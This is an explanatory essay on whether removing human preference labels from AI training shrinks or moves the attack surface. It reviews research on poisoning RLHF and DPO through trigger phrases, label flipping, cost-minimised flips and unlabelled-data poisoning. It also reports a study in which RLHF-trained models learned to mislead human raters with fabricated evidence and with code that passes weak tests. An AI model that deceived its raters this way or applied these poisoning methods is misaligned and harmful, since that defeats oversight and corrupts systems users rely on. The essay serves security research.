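# Does removing human labels from AI oversight shrink the attack surface or only move it?

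## What does it mean to remove human labels, and how can attack surfaces be compared?

Developers first train a large language model to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. The result, a pretrained or base model, can continue almost any document but has no particular tendency to be helpful or honest. A second round of training is meant to supply that tendency, and it needs an oversight signal that marks outputs as good or bad. Monitoring needs one too, since a detector has to flag outputs or files that look wrong.

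The signal usually comes from people. A worker reads two answers to the same question and records which is better, and that record is a preference label. Labels are expensive, and He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that once a model matches human experts in a field, people can no longer judge its work there reliably. These problems have led to interest in label-free methods, which compute the signal without human judgements of individual examples.

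Human labellers can lie, take bribes or lose control of their accounts. Removing them removes these risks, but something has to replace their labels, and someone may be able to tamper with that too.

### Training on what people prefer

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its model GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT. The paper is old for the field, but *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, still uses it as its example of a training pipeline.

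To train GPT-3 with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), OpenAI hired 40 contractors, chosen through a screening test. The contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. They then ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A second network, the reward model, learned from these rankings to predict which answers a contractor would prefer. Finally, the language model answered prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to get higher scores.

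No human labelled anything in that last step, so even here most of the feedback comes from a machine. A bad label affects training indirectly, by distorting the reward model, which then scores answers that no labeller saw.

The prompts came mostly from customers who typed them into OpenAI's public test interface. Ouyang and colleagues accepted at most 200 prompts per user ID, which limits how much a customer can contribute through one account. They also acknowledge that the model learned mostly the preferences of their labellers and researchers.

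An earlier OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), shows how inconsistent such labels can be. The researchers wrote instructions and about 100 example comparisons, and an outside company, Scale, supplied the labels. On some tasks that required choosing among four texts, the researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time. With that much honest disagreement, a single dishonest label would be very hard to detect. The researchers also called it "perilous" to have the same pool of workers judge the finished model, because a model that has learned the workers' quirks will please them. Ouyang and colleagues later recruited labellers who had produced no training data, and these new labellers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original labellers did.

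The reward model does not have to be a separate network. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the problem that RLHF tries to solve: find the language model π that earns the highest expected reward r, minus a penalty, with weight β, for drifting away from a reference model π_ref. For a prompt x and an answer y, this problem has an exact solution:

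π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, and computing it is impractical. Solving for the reward instead gives:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The standard model of how people choose uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the awkward Z term cancels. The resulting training objective contains only the language model, the reference model and the preference labels. Training on it raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, most strongly where the model ranks the two in the wrong order.

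This is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which was originally tested on models of up to 6 billion parameters. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as simpler to implement and more stable than RLHF. DPO removes the separate reward model as a target for attackers, but it keeps the labels, which now train the language model directly. The labels may also come from more people, since Rafailov and colleagues remark that developers would in practice like to reuse public preference datasets.

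### Training without preference labels

Label-free methods differ mainly in where the reward signal comes from. He et al. call a reward intrinsic if the model alone generates it. An intrinsic reward may measure the model's confidence, scoring answers by how much probability the model gave their words, or it may measure agreement among several answers to the same question. One such method groups sampled answers by meaning and rewards each answer according to the size of its group, so a clustering algorithm replaces the judge. External rewards come from other sources, such as how well the model predicts the next stretch of an unlabelled text, or whether it can reconstruct an input from its own output.

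A rather different approach is to have the model produce the missing labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call theirs internal coherence maximization (ICM). It begins with unlabelled claims, for instance that a certain solution to a maths problem is correct, and gives about eight of them random labels, true or false. It then picks one claim at a time and assigns the label that the pretrained model finds most probable given all the other labels, repairing contradictions as it goes. The aim is to raise a score:

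U = α · P − I

P adds up the log-probability of each label given all the others, I counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between them. The search keeps any change that raises U. It also keeps some changes that lower U, but does so less often as it proceeds.

The method works at a realistic scale. Wen and colleagues used it to have the pretrained version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of outputs, then trained a reward model on those labels and an assistant against that reward model. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. The pipeline is still RLHF with a reward model, and only the source of the comparisons has changed.

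In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can improve by consulting itself because the supervision was already in the pretrained model, and that the full pipeline, including pretraining, is semi-supervised. If they are right, removing human labels keeps human judgement in the system but changes its source from a few dozen people under contract to everyone whose writing ended up in the pretraining data.

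People also still make choices, though fewer of them. In ICM, someone picks the claims and describes what the labels are supposed to mean (for the assistant, which output is more helpful, harmless and honest). Someone also supplies the rule for contradictions, such as that two different answers to one question cannot both be true. Without that rule, the search on a dataset of paired assistant responses almost always ended up giving every item the same label. People also set the value of α, which Wen and colleagues start at 50 and sometimes lower when the search is slow. Methods that reward agreement need a program to extract the final answer from a long response and a rule for when two answers count as the same. Such a rule is easy to write for mathematics, but many other tasks have no obvious one.

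Someone also has to decide when to stop training. He et al. found that training on intrinsic rewards first helps and then hurts, whichever method they used. According to *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), the collapse depends on the number of training problems, so the choice of dataset size also matters. The obvious way to detect when training starts to hurt is to keep testing the model on questions with known answers, which are themselves labels.

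The smallest human contribution is one bit, as in contrast-consistent search (CCS), a 2022 method that looks for a direction in a model's internal activations separating true statements from false ones. CCS uses only the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both hold. Its training objective does not determine which end of the direction is "true", so a human has to supply that bit. When Wen and colleagues compared CCS with ICM, they used labels to score both orientations and reported the better one, as the original CCS paper had done. ICM has since beaten CCS, 91% to 63%, on a test of common misconceptions, but CCS still shows how a label-free method can depend on a human choice. Whoever sets the orientation, or writes the contradiction rule, influences every example, whereas one labeller out of forty influences only a fraction of the comparisons.

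### What an attack surface is

The term "attack surface" comes from software security. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing proposed comparing the security of two versions of a system by counting the opportunities for attack instead of the known bugs. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007) made the idea more systematic in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, and Manadhata and Wing (2011) published a journal version, *An Attack Surface Metric*. They define the attack surface as the subset of a system's resources that an attacker can use to do damage: the procedures that take in or send out data, the channels that connect the system to the outside, and stored data that outsiders can alter. A training set fits the last category well, because an attacker can write to a file that the system later reads.

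Manadhata and colleagues point out that counting these resources is misleading because some are far more useful to an attacker than others. They weight each resource by the damage an attacker could do through it, divided by the effort of gaining access to it. If a system has a large attack surface, an attacker is likely to need less effort to exploit its flaws and will do more harm, but the system does not necessarily have many flaws.

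Two features of this work carry over to AI oversight. First, the measure is relative. It compares systems that do similar jobs, and two ways of training an assistant surely qualify. Second, the weights matter more than the count. The arithmetic does not carry over, because in software a program's privileges give a rough idea of the possible damage, and training data has no privilege levels. The nearest substitutes come from experiments. They are the poisoning rate (the share of the training data that the attacker controls) for effort, and the attack success rate (the share of test cases in which the attacker gets the intended behaviour) for damage.

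### Attackers and kinds of attack

Such numbers mean little without a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and powers. *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (Biggio, Rieck and colleagues, 2014) gives one for a system without labels, an open-source tool that groups malicious programs by what they do when they run. The attacker's goal is to scramble the groups. Anyone can submit files to the public services from which analysts collect samples, so the attacker can add files but cannot change anyone else's. The attacker chooses a set of samples A′ from the feasible manipulations Ω to maximise the expected value of g(A′; θ), where g measures success and θ stands for the facts about the system that the attacker may be unsure of.

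Biggio and colleagues assumed in their experiments that the attacker had perfect knowledge, and a poisoning rate of 3% was enough to subvert the grouping. That is a worst case against a single tool. Mohus and Li (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning*, later reviewed 86 papers and found poisoning attacks on most types of unsupervised learning. They also found that success depends heavily on what the attacker knows, so an outsider who has to guess the algorithm should expect to do worse.

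Poisoning changes what a system learns from, while evasion gives a finished model an input it will get wrong. Removing human labels changes the training, so this comparison is mostly about poisoning, which Vassilev and colleagues say applies to every learning paradigm. Evasion matters where a finished reward model or detector provides the oversight.

An indiscriminate poisoning attack aims to degrade the system for everyone, and it usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures. A targeted attack changes the output on a few inputs the attacker chooses while barely changing average accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues call this kind "notoriously challenging to defend against". A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. To exploit a backdoor, the attacker has to get the trigger into both the training data and the finished model's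 input.

It also matters which parts of the data the attacker controls. In label flipping, the attacker changes the labels but not the inputs, while in clean-label poisoning the attacker supplies inputs that someone else labels. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples than backdoors whose author also controls the labels, so taking away control of the labels ought to make attacks harder.

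An attacker who poisons unlabelled data controls the inputs but not the labels, as in a clean-label attack on supervised training. In the supervised case, however, the labels come from a labeller who is honest, or at least independent of the attacker. A label-free method may instead train on pseudo-labels, which an algorithm guesses from data that includes the attacker's. Results on clean-label attacks may therefore make label-free training look safer than it is.

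Vassilev and colleagues leave out failures that need no attacker. The collapse of intrinsic rewards can happen without one, so it belongs in the comparison only if someone could cause it deliberately or use it to hide an attack.

### How to compare the two pipelines

We can therefore compare attack surfaces using four tests. The first is which entry points close and which open when the labels are removed. The second is how much access an attack needs, both in the share of data it must poison and in knowledge of the system. The third is how much damage the attack does. The fourth, which the software metric lacks, is whether anyone would notice, because an attack that the developer catches before release achieves very little.

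The attack surface shrinks if the same attacker, with the same budget, can do clearly less harm after the change, or can do the same harm only with a clearly higher chance of being discovered. It moves if the old route closes but another gives a similar result for similar effort. It grows if the new route is easier, more damaging or better hidden. The result can differ between attackers. The same change may remove every opportunity for a contractor who wants to introduce a bias, yet help the owner of a popular website.

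The table applies the first test to InstructGPT and to the assistant that Wen and colleagues trained with ICM, with notes where other methods differ.

| Part of the pipeline | Who can write to it with preference labels | Who can write to it without them | Effect of removing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Anyone whose pages the developer collects | The same people | Stays open, and now also shapes the signal |
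| Prompts and other inputs | Customers and labellers | Whoever supplies the unlabelled examples | Stays open, and now also shapes the signal |
| Judgements of individual outputs | Contractors, labelling companies, publishers of preference datasets | Nobody directly | Closes |
| Definition of "better" | Staff who write the labelling instructions | Staff who write the task description | Stays open |
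| Contradiction rules, answer extractors | Not needed | Staff, and authors of any code they import | Opens |
| Reward model | Staff with access to training (no such part in DPO) | The same staff (no such part if the method computes rewards directly) | Depends on the method |
| Which side counts as "true" | The labellers, through their labels | With CCS, staff or a few labelled examples | Opens in some methods |
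| Settings and stopping point | Staff | Staff | Stays open, and more depends on it |
| Final evaluation | Labellers, labelled benchmarks | Labelled benchmarks, another reward model | Stays open |

Removing human labels closes an entry point that was open to people with little privilege, such as a contractor at a labelling company. The entry points it opens are available mostly to the developer's own staff, who could do great harm with or without human labels. If these were the only changes, the attack surface would have shrunk.

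The first two rows complicate the comparison. The same outsiders can write to the same places as before, so counting entry points shows no change there. But in the label-free pipeline, their text is both material the model learns from and evidence about which outputs are good, and no independent judge is there to contradict it. Only poisoning experiments can settle how much this adds to the possible damage. That increase has to be weighed against how useful the closed entry point was to attackers, which depends on how few corrupt labels it takes to distort a reward model.

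## What can an attacker do by corrupting preference labels?

Reward models turn labels into scores by means of a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For a prompt x and two answers y and z, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a judge prefers y:

P(y beats z) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r is the reward. If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%, and a lead of about 1.39 makes it 80%. Training searches for the rewards that make the recorded labels most probable, which means minimising the loss

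L(r) = −Σ log σ(w · [r(x, y) − r(x, z)])

The sum runs over all comparisons, and w is 1 if the label favours y and −1 if it favours z.

Suppose 100 judges compare the same two answers and 80 of them prefer A. The best fit then gives A a lead of log(80/20), or 1.39. To put B ahead, an attacker has to flip 31 of the 80 votes for A, which leaves A with 49 votes and B with 51. Corrupting 31% of the labels is hard, so preference labels would be fairly safe if every attack required corrupting that many.

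Real datasets rarely collect 100 votes on one pair. In HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset that many poisoning researchers use, a single annotator wrote each prompt and ranked its two answers. A reward model can learn the majority preference from such data only by generalising across similar comparisons. The attacker therefore needs a majority only among the comparisons relevant to one question, which takes very few labels if the question is unusual enough. For example, if 500 prompts in a set of 100,000 comparisons contained an odd phrase and the attacker labelled all 500, those labels would be 0.5% of the data but the only evidence about the phrase. The reward model could then learn the attacker's rule without getting anything else wrong.

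Random label errors do much less damage. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) flipped HH-RLHF labels at random and trained two reward models on them, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Wu had to flip 16% of the labels to halve the average gap between the rewards of preferred and rejected answers in the smaller model, and 33% in the larger. When Wu instead chose which pairs to flip, flipping the 30% with the closest answers nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the 30% with the clearest winners left it largely intact. Accuracy at picking the preferred answer was a poor warning sign, since it fell by only 0.9 percentage points when Wu flipped 10% of the labels.

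### Getting a backdoor past reinforcement learning

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tried the rare-phrase attack on a full RLHF pipeline. Their attacker is an annotator who writes harmful prompts, ends each one with a secret trigger, and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The attacker wants an assistant that complies with any harmful request containing the trigger but otherwise behaves safely. To simulate this, they added a trigger to a random share of the prompts in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and swapped the labels on those pairs. They attacked the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2, which are small and old by current standards.

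The reward model was easy to corrupt. When trained on clean data, it gave the safer answer a higher reward in about 75% of test pairs. After the attacker poisoned 0.5% of the data, or 212 comparisons, that figure fell to about 44% on prompts with the trigger, so the harmful answer got the higher reward in most pairs. With 4% of the data poisoned, it fell to about 30%. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger did not change even with 10% of the data poisoned, so a developer running the usual tests would have seen nothing wrong.

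But the backdoor appeared in the finished assistant only at a poisoning rate of about 5%, which was ten times as high and amounted to roughly 2,100 comparisons.

Most of this gap arises because, in the last stage of training, the attacker supplies neither the answers, which the language model writes, nor the scores, which the reward model assigns. Rando and Tramèr used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, for this stage. If the language model seldom writes harmful answers, a corrupted reward model has few chances to reward one. At 44% accuracy, the reward model also still scores the safe answer higher in 44 pairs out of 100, so across many prompts the pushes towards safe and harmful answers largely cancel.

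Poisoning more of the preference data makes the reward model more confident in its wrong preferences. It also puts more prompts with the trigger into reinforcement learning, because Rando and Tramèr assume that this stage uses the same prompts as reward model training. They call this assumption crucial. A developer who used fresh prompts for reinforcement learning would presumably never show the model the trigger during that stage. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF resists bad labels because it already has to cope with annotators who honestly disagree.

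The 5% threshold depends on the training setup and on which prompts the attack targets. The attack also worked at 3%, though less well, when PPO ran for two passes over the data instead of one, or when it was limited to prompts about murder. The threshold could be higher than 5% for someone who controls only preference labels, because Rando and Tramèr, for simplicity, also poisoned the earlier stage where the model learns to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning). They report, though, that the attack still works when that stage is clean.

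More recent work casts some doubt on that. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned the imitation and preference stages separately and then together, using four open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Corrupting 5% of the preference labels alone produced almost no backdoor after PPO. Corrupting 2% of the refusal examples in the imitation stage alone gave the attacker over 90% success at first, but honest preference training then removed the backdoor. When the attacker poisoned both stages, the backdoor survived in the larger models. A developer who tests each stage separately would thus wrongly conclude that the pipeline is safe.

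The evidence on corrupting labels alone is limited, though. Sanderson and colleagues attribute that result to their 1.7-billion-parameter model, which elsewhere in the paper also resists the combined attack. It seems well supported that reinforcement learning hinders an attacker who controls only labels, and that an accomplice earlier in the pipeline helps such an attacker a lot.

### Attacks on direct preference optimisation

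DPO lacks this protection because the training pair already contains the harmful answer, so the model never has to come up with it on its own during training.

In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) ran essentially the same backdoor attack on DPO, with the same part of HH-RLHF and three models of about 7 billion parameters. They also let the attacker choose which pairs to poison. The attacker first trains a model on the clean data. DPO derives a reward from the language model's probabilities, and the attacker scores each pair by how much higher this reward is for the preferred answer than for the rejected one. The attacker then adds the trigger to the highest-scoring pairs and flips their labels.

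Pathmanathan and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. After five passes over the data, Llama 2 scored 3.42 with 0.5% selected poison, 2.26 with 0.5% random poison, and 3.43 with 4% random poison. In this experiment, poisoning selected pairs did about as much damage as poisoning eight times as many random ones. The selected pairs were the clear-cut kind whose corruption did the least damage in Wu's experiment, but Wu measured a different target, the overall quality of a reward model. The same kind of selection had not helped Rando and Tramèr much against PPO.

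To select which pairs to poison, an attacker needs the full clean dataset and a copy of the victim model to train on it. A different model may not work as a substitute, because the most useful pairs for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for the other two models. A contractor who sees only a stream of pairs to label could not carry out this attack. The trigger matters even more than the selection. Without a trigger, an attacker who selected pairs still had to poison about 25% of the data to match the effect of poisoning 50% at random, and Pathmanathan and colleagues consider even 25% impractical.

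Poisoning randomly chosen pairs can also work against DPO, at slightly higher poisoning rates. In experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, flipping 1.5% of the pairs gave 93% attack success on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and flipping 2% gave 100%. When an accomplice corrupted 0.5% of the refusal examples in the imitation stage (about 22 examples), flipping 1% of the pairs was enough for 100% success.

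*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a less alarming result from DPO runs in which 10% of the preference pairs were poisoned. After training, the two models, from the Pythia and Qwen families, preferred the attacker's answer on about 99% of the poisoned pairs, up from 7% and 1%. But on new prompts, they wrote the kind of answer the attacker wanted much less reliably, possibly because DPO only raises one answer relative to another, which doesn't necessarily make the attacker's answer likely. A low poisoning rate can therefore teach a model a preference without controlling what it writes. Rando and Tramèr found a similar but larger gap between reward model and assistant.

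### Does size protect a model?

*POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) made the broadest comparison, covering 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, mostly trained with DPO. One of its attacks makes a model mention a chosen subject, such as a car company or a politician, whenever the trigger appears. The attacker does more than flip labels, using another language model to insert the subject's name into the preferred answers. With 3% of the data poisoned, the increase in mentions, averaged over four subjects, ranged from under 1 percentage point in one model to 82 points in another.

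Model size did not explain the differences. In the Qwen-2.5 family the effect rose from 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 78 at 14 billion, then fell to 54 at 32 billion. In the Yi-1.5 family the larger model was slightly more resistant. A second attack was closer to pure label flipping. It added a trigger to 5% of the prompts in another public dataset and swapped the labels to favour answers that were worse in one respect. This did far more damage to helpfulness and instruction-following than to honesty.

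Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate and found that the logarithm of the number of mentions grows roughly in a straight line with it. They take this to mean that even a little poison can change a model's behaviour dramatically. Their own formulas point to something more like a threshold. For Llama-3-8b and the car company, the fitted line is

log f = 143.37 · p − 7.41

where f is the share of answers that mention the company and p is the poisoning rate as a fraction. With no poison this gives 0.06%. At a rate of 0.5% it gives 0.12%, which is double but would hardly be worth an attacker's trouble. At 3% it gives about 4.5%, and at 5% nearly 80%.

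The threshold depends heavily on the trigger, however. The trigger in this example was a short question that is common in conversation. When Fu and colleagues replaced it with a phrase that looked out of place, the attack's success at a 3% poisoning rate rose from 6 to 94 points. This fits the arithmetic of rare patterns, since honest data contains many examples of ordinary questions and almost none of odd phrases. It may also explain why a variant of DPO designed for noisy labels gave hardly any protection in their tests of the second attack, since such methods assume that errors are random, while the errors that create a backdoor are consistent with each other.

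PoisonBench covers models up to 32 billion parameters, and Sanderson and colleagues' 2026 work covers models up to 8 billion. The results show no consistent trend across these sizes, so there is little basis for extrapolating to the largest commercial models in either direction.

### When the attacker can only flip labels

Many annotators cannot put a trigger into the prompts, because they receive a prompt and two answers and only pick one of the answers. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) asked how few labels such an annotator must falsify to steer a reward model to a chosen target.

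If d is the lead of y over z in one comparison, the derivative of the loss with respect to d is σ(d) − 1 when the label favours y and σ(d) when it favours z. Flipping the label therefore changes the derivative by exactly 1, whatever d is. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) prove the corresponding result for DPO with a simple (log-linear) kind of model, where each flip shifts the gradient by an amount that stays constant throughout training.

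Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of n features of the answer. The push from a flip then points along the difference between the two answers' features, and only the total of the pushes affects the result. For example, suppose the only feature is the answer's length. In one comparison the losing answer is three lines longer than the winner, and in three other comparisons it is one line longer. Flipping the first label has exactly the same effect on the reward model as flipping the other three, so an attacker can make one flip instead of three.

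Kusaka and colleagues generalise this to N comparisons. Let θ_O list the probabilities that honest labels favour the first answer in each pair, and let θ_A list the same probabilities after some attack that already works. Let Φ be the table of feature differences, with n rows and N columns. The cheapest attack with the same effect changes the probabilities by the ζ that solves

minimise ‖ζ‖ subject to Φζ = Φ(θ_A − θ_O) and −θ_O ≤ ζ ≤ 1 − θ_O

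The equation guarantees the same reward model, and the inequalities keep every probability between 0 and 1. The problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum, and standard software can solve it.

The equation imposes n conditions on N unknowns. If the comparisons far outnumber the features, a huge number of different labellings lead to the same reward model, and the attacker can take the cheapest. The lower bound on the cost shows the same thing. With δ = θ_A − θ_O,

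cost ≥ ‖Pδ‖₂² / ‖Pδ‖∗

The projection P keeps only the part of the label changes that the features can represent. If the attacker's effort is measured by the number of flips, the denominator is the largest entry of Pδ. P keeps at most n directions out of N, so when n is small, most of a scattered set of flips lies outside them and is wasted, and an efficient attacker leaves that part out. With fixed features, giving the reward model a richer set never reduces the effort an attack takes.

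Kusaka and colleagues tested how much this reduces the number of flips in practice, using RankPoison, a 2024 attack that flips labels to make a model write longer answers without changing much else. They set RankPoison to flip 5% of the labels, computed the version with fewer flips, and trained three models with DPO on each set of labels.

| Dataset and number of comparisons | Model and number of features | Fewer flips | Longer answers, original attack | Longer answers, cheaper attack |
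|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, 73,907 | Phi-3.5-mini, 3,072 | 13.4% | +44% | +40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, 73,907 | Llama-2-7b, 4,096 | 10.6% | +29% | +29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, 73,907 | Llama-2-13b, 5,120 | 8.2% | +25% | +37% |
| HH-RLHF, 160,800 | Phi-3.5-mini, 3,072 | 30.4% | +55% | +27% |
| HH-RLHF, 160,800 | Llama-2-7b, 4,096 | 29.8% | +108% | +87% |
| HH-RLHF, 160,800 | Llama-2-13b, 5,120 | 20.0% | +163% | +127% |

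As the theory predicts, the method saved more where there was more data per feature. A third dataset had only 3,820 comparisons, and setting some of them aside for testing left fewer comparisons than features. The method saved nothing on that dataset.

These savings are smaller than the theory might suggest. In the best case, the attacker still has to flip about 3.5% of the labels in HH-RLHF (some 5,600) instead of 5%, and the attack loses half its effect. One likely reason is that RankPoison's flips already push in a common direction, so there are fewer wasted flips to remove than in a random set. In simulations with artificial data, savings grew faster with dataset size for random flips than for RankPoison.

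The theory also favours the attacker. It assumes the attacker has the whole labelled dataset, knows the features, and can shift a probability by any fraction, whereas a real annotator either flips a label or leaves it. It also holds the features fixed, although DPO changes the entire model. Kusaka and colleagues acknowledge these idealisations, and their experiments show that the method can still work without them, though less well. For models whose features change in training, their worst-case bound is lower still, but they think it is probably too pessimistic to describe any real attack.

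Yang and colleagues show that if the attacker has to flip whole labels, deciding whether an attack is possible is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case quickly. They also prove that the attacker needs at least ‖g‖/(2β) flips, where g is the slope of the honest loss at the attacker's target, which measures how strongly honest data pulls away from that target. A defender could use this bound, along with a test that can certify that no attack with a given number of flips will reach the target, whatever algorithm the attacker uses. So far these results cover only simple models, and the experiments are very small. The researchers planted attacks of 7 or 10 flips in sets of at most 401 comparisons and checked whether their algorithms could find them.

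An annotator who can only flip labels needs thousands of false labels to shift a general tendency, such as the length of answers. An annotator who can also write prompts can plant a hidden behaviour with a few hundred false labels.

### Misleading honest raters

Even without an attacker, training on preference labels rewards whatever people approve of, including wrong answers that look right. This is a security problem as well as a quality problem, because raters who have trouble spotting a model's own errors will also have trouble spotting errors an attacker planted.

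In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens under ordinary RLHF, when nobody intends it. They used two tasks that have correct answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of similar size wrote short programs.

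For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained against two reward models, one built from human judgements of such arguments and one from general preferences collected on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming. A pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests, so the team rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. The final judges were 35 freelancers, who had three minutes per reading question, and 10 students, who had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more when they judged correctly.

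After RLHF, people approved of the models' answers more often, by 6 to 9 percentage points in the reading task and 14 in programming. The answers were hardly any more correct. The clearest measure is how often people accepted an answer that was wrong:

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
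| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues computed these rates on questions that both the original and the trained model got wrong, so a change in question difficulty cannot explain them. The judges also put in no less effort, spending slightly more time on the trained model's programs and writing slightly more tests. In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers and contradicted itself less. In programming, its faulty code was harder to read and tended to pass the judges' own tests. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often. The problem is therefore the training signal, and training more effectively on the same signal would probably make it worse.

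The judges had only three minutes for a long passage, the programming reward was unusually crude, and both models are small by 2026 standards. People would surely catch more with more time or better tools, but the raters' weakness does not seem specific to one experiment. In a 2026 study, Wu asked 50 people to compare pairs of AI answers and justify their choices. In 200 cases, Wu secretly showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had picked it. They failed to object in 91% of those cases, and many explained why the rejected answer was better.

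## Does learning from unlabelled data prevent poisoning?

Learning from unlabelled data prevents attacks that flip labels, because there are no labels to flip. Researchers have mostly used image models to study whether it also makes poisoning harder overall. These models often learn in two steps. First, an encoder, a network that turns each picture into a list of numbers, learns from a large unlabelled collection. Then someone trains a simple classifier on those numbers, using a small set of correctly labelled pictures. In most of the attacks below, the attacker can tamper with only the unlabelled collection.

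None of these models oversees another AI system. They are useful here because they take little compute to train, so researchers can try similar attacks with and without labels.

### How a picture becomes its own label

A popular contrastive method called SimCLR takes a batch of K pictures and makes two altered copies of each, called views, by cropping it at random, flipping it and changing its colours. The network turns view i into a vector u_i. Liu, Jia and Gong (2022), in *PoisonedEncoder*, give the loss for two views i and j of the same picture as

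ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(u_i, u_j)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(u_i, u_k)/τ) ]

The sum runs over all 2K − 1 views k other than i. Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The temperature τ sets how much small differences in similarity count.

The fraction is the probability of picking view i's partner from all the other views. With 512 pictures, there are 1,023 other views. If they are all equally similar to view i, the loss is log(1,023), or about 6.9. If the partner has a similarity of 0.9, the others have a similarity of 0, and τ is 0.1, the probability is 89% and the loss is 0.12. Training therefore makes the two views of each picture more similar to each other and less similar to views of other pictures.

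The formula counts two views as the same thing if they came from the same file, regardless of what the picture shows, so whoever makes the file decides what the encoder should treat as alike.

Liu, Jia and Gong built an attack on learning from unlabelled data. Their attacker wants a classifier to get one particular picture wrong, for instance to mistake a certain stop sign for a speed limit sign. The attacker collects 50 pictures of speed limit signs and adds composite images to the training data, each showing the stop sign next to one of the 50. Training takes two random crops of each image, and whenever one lands on the stop sign and the other on the speed limit sign, the loss pushes the network to represent the two signs similarly. The attacker does not need to know the rest of the data, the network or the exact loss.

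The researchers added 500 composites to CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small pictures, for a poisoning rate of 1%. The average similarity between the target and pictures of the attacker's chosen class rose from 0.18 to 0.69. Classifiers built on the encoder then made the mistake the attacker wanted in 8 of 10 trials when sorting everyday objects, 9 of 10 when checking for face masks and 5 of 10 when sorting satellite pictures. The mask task has only two classes, so any mistake is the one the attacker wants. Accuracy on other pictures hardly changed.

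The labels that trained those classifiers were all correct, but they did not help because the encoder had already put the target among pictures of the wrong class. Training the encoder without random cropping reduced the attack to 1 success in 10, but it also cut accuracy on everyday objects from 72% to 39%. A developer therefore can't remove the weakness this way without making the encoder much less accurate.

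### How a guessed label spreads

Semi-supervised learning combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. The model predicts a label for each unlabelled picture, called a pseudo-label, and trains on it if the model is confident enough. One method requires 95% confidence. The attacker tries to make the model assign wrong pseudo-labels.

*Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) shows how an attacker can poison a model through its unlabelled data. Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify a certain photo of a dog as a bird. Adding the photo by itself fails because the model classifies it as a dog. The attacker instead adds a chain of pictures that changes gradually from a labelled bird into the dog photo. The model learns the bird from its correct label. The first picture in the chain looks almost identical to the bird, so the model classifies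 it as a bird too, becomes confident and trains on that guess. This makes the model more likely to classify the second picture as a bird, and so on down the chain. In one run, the model had learned the start of the chain after about ten passes over the data, and the bird label reached the dog photo after about 80.

The chain of pictures must have no large gaps. When Carlini put too few pictures near the target, the label spread only about nine-tenths of the way along the chain.

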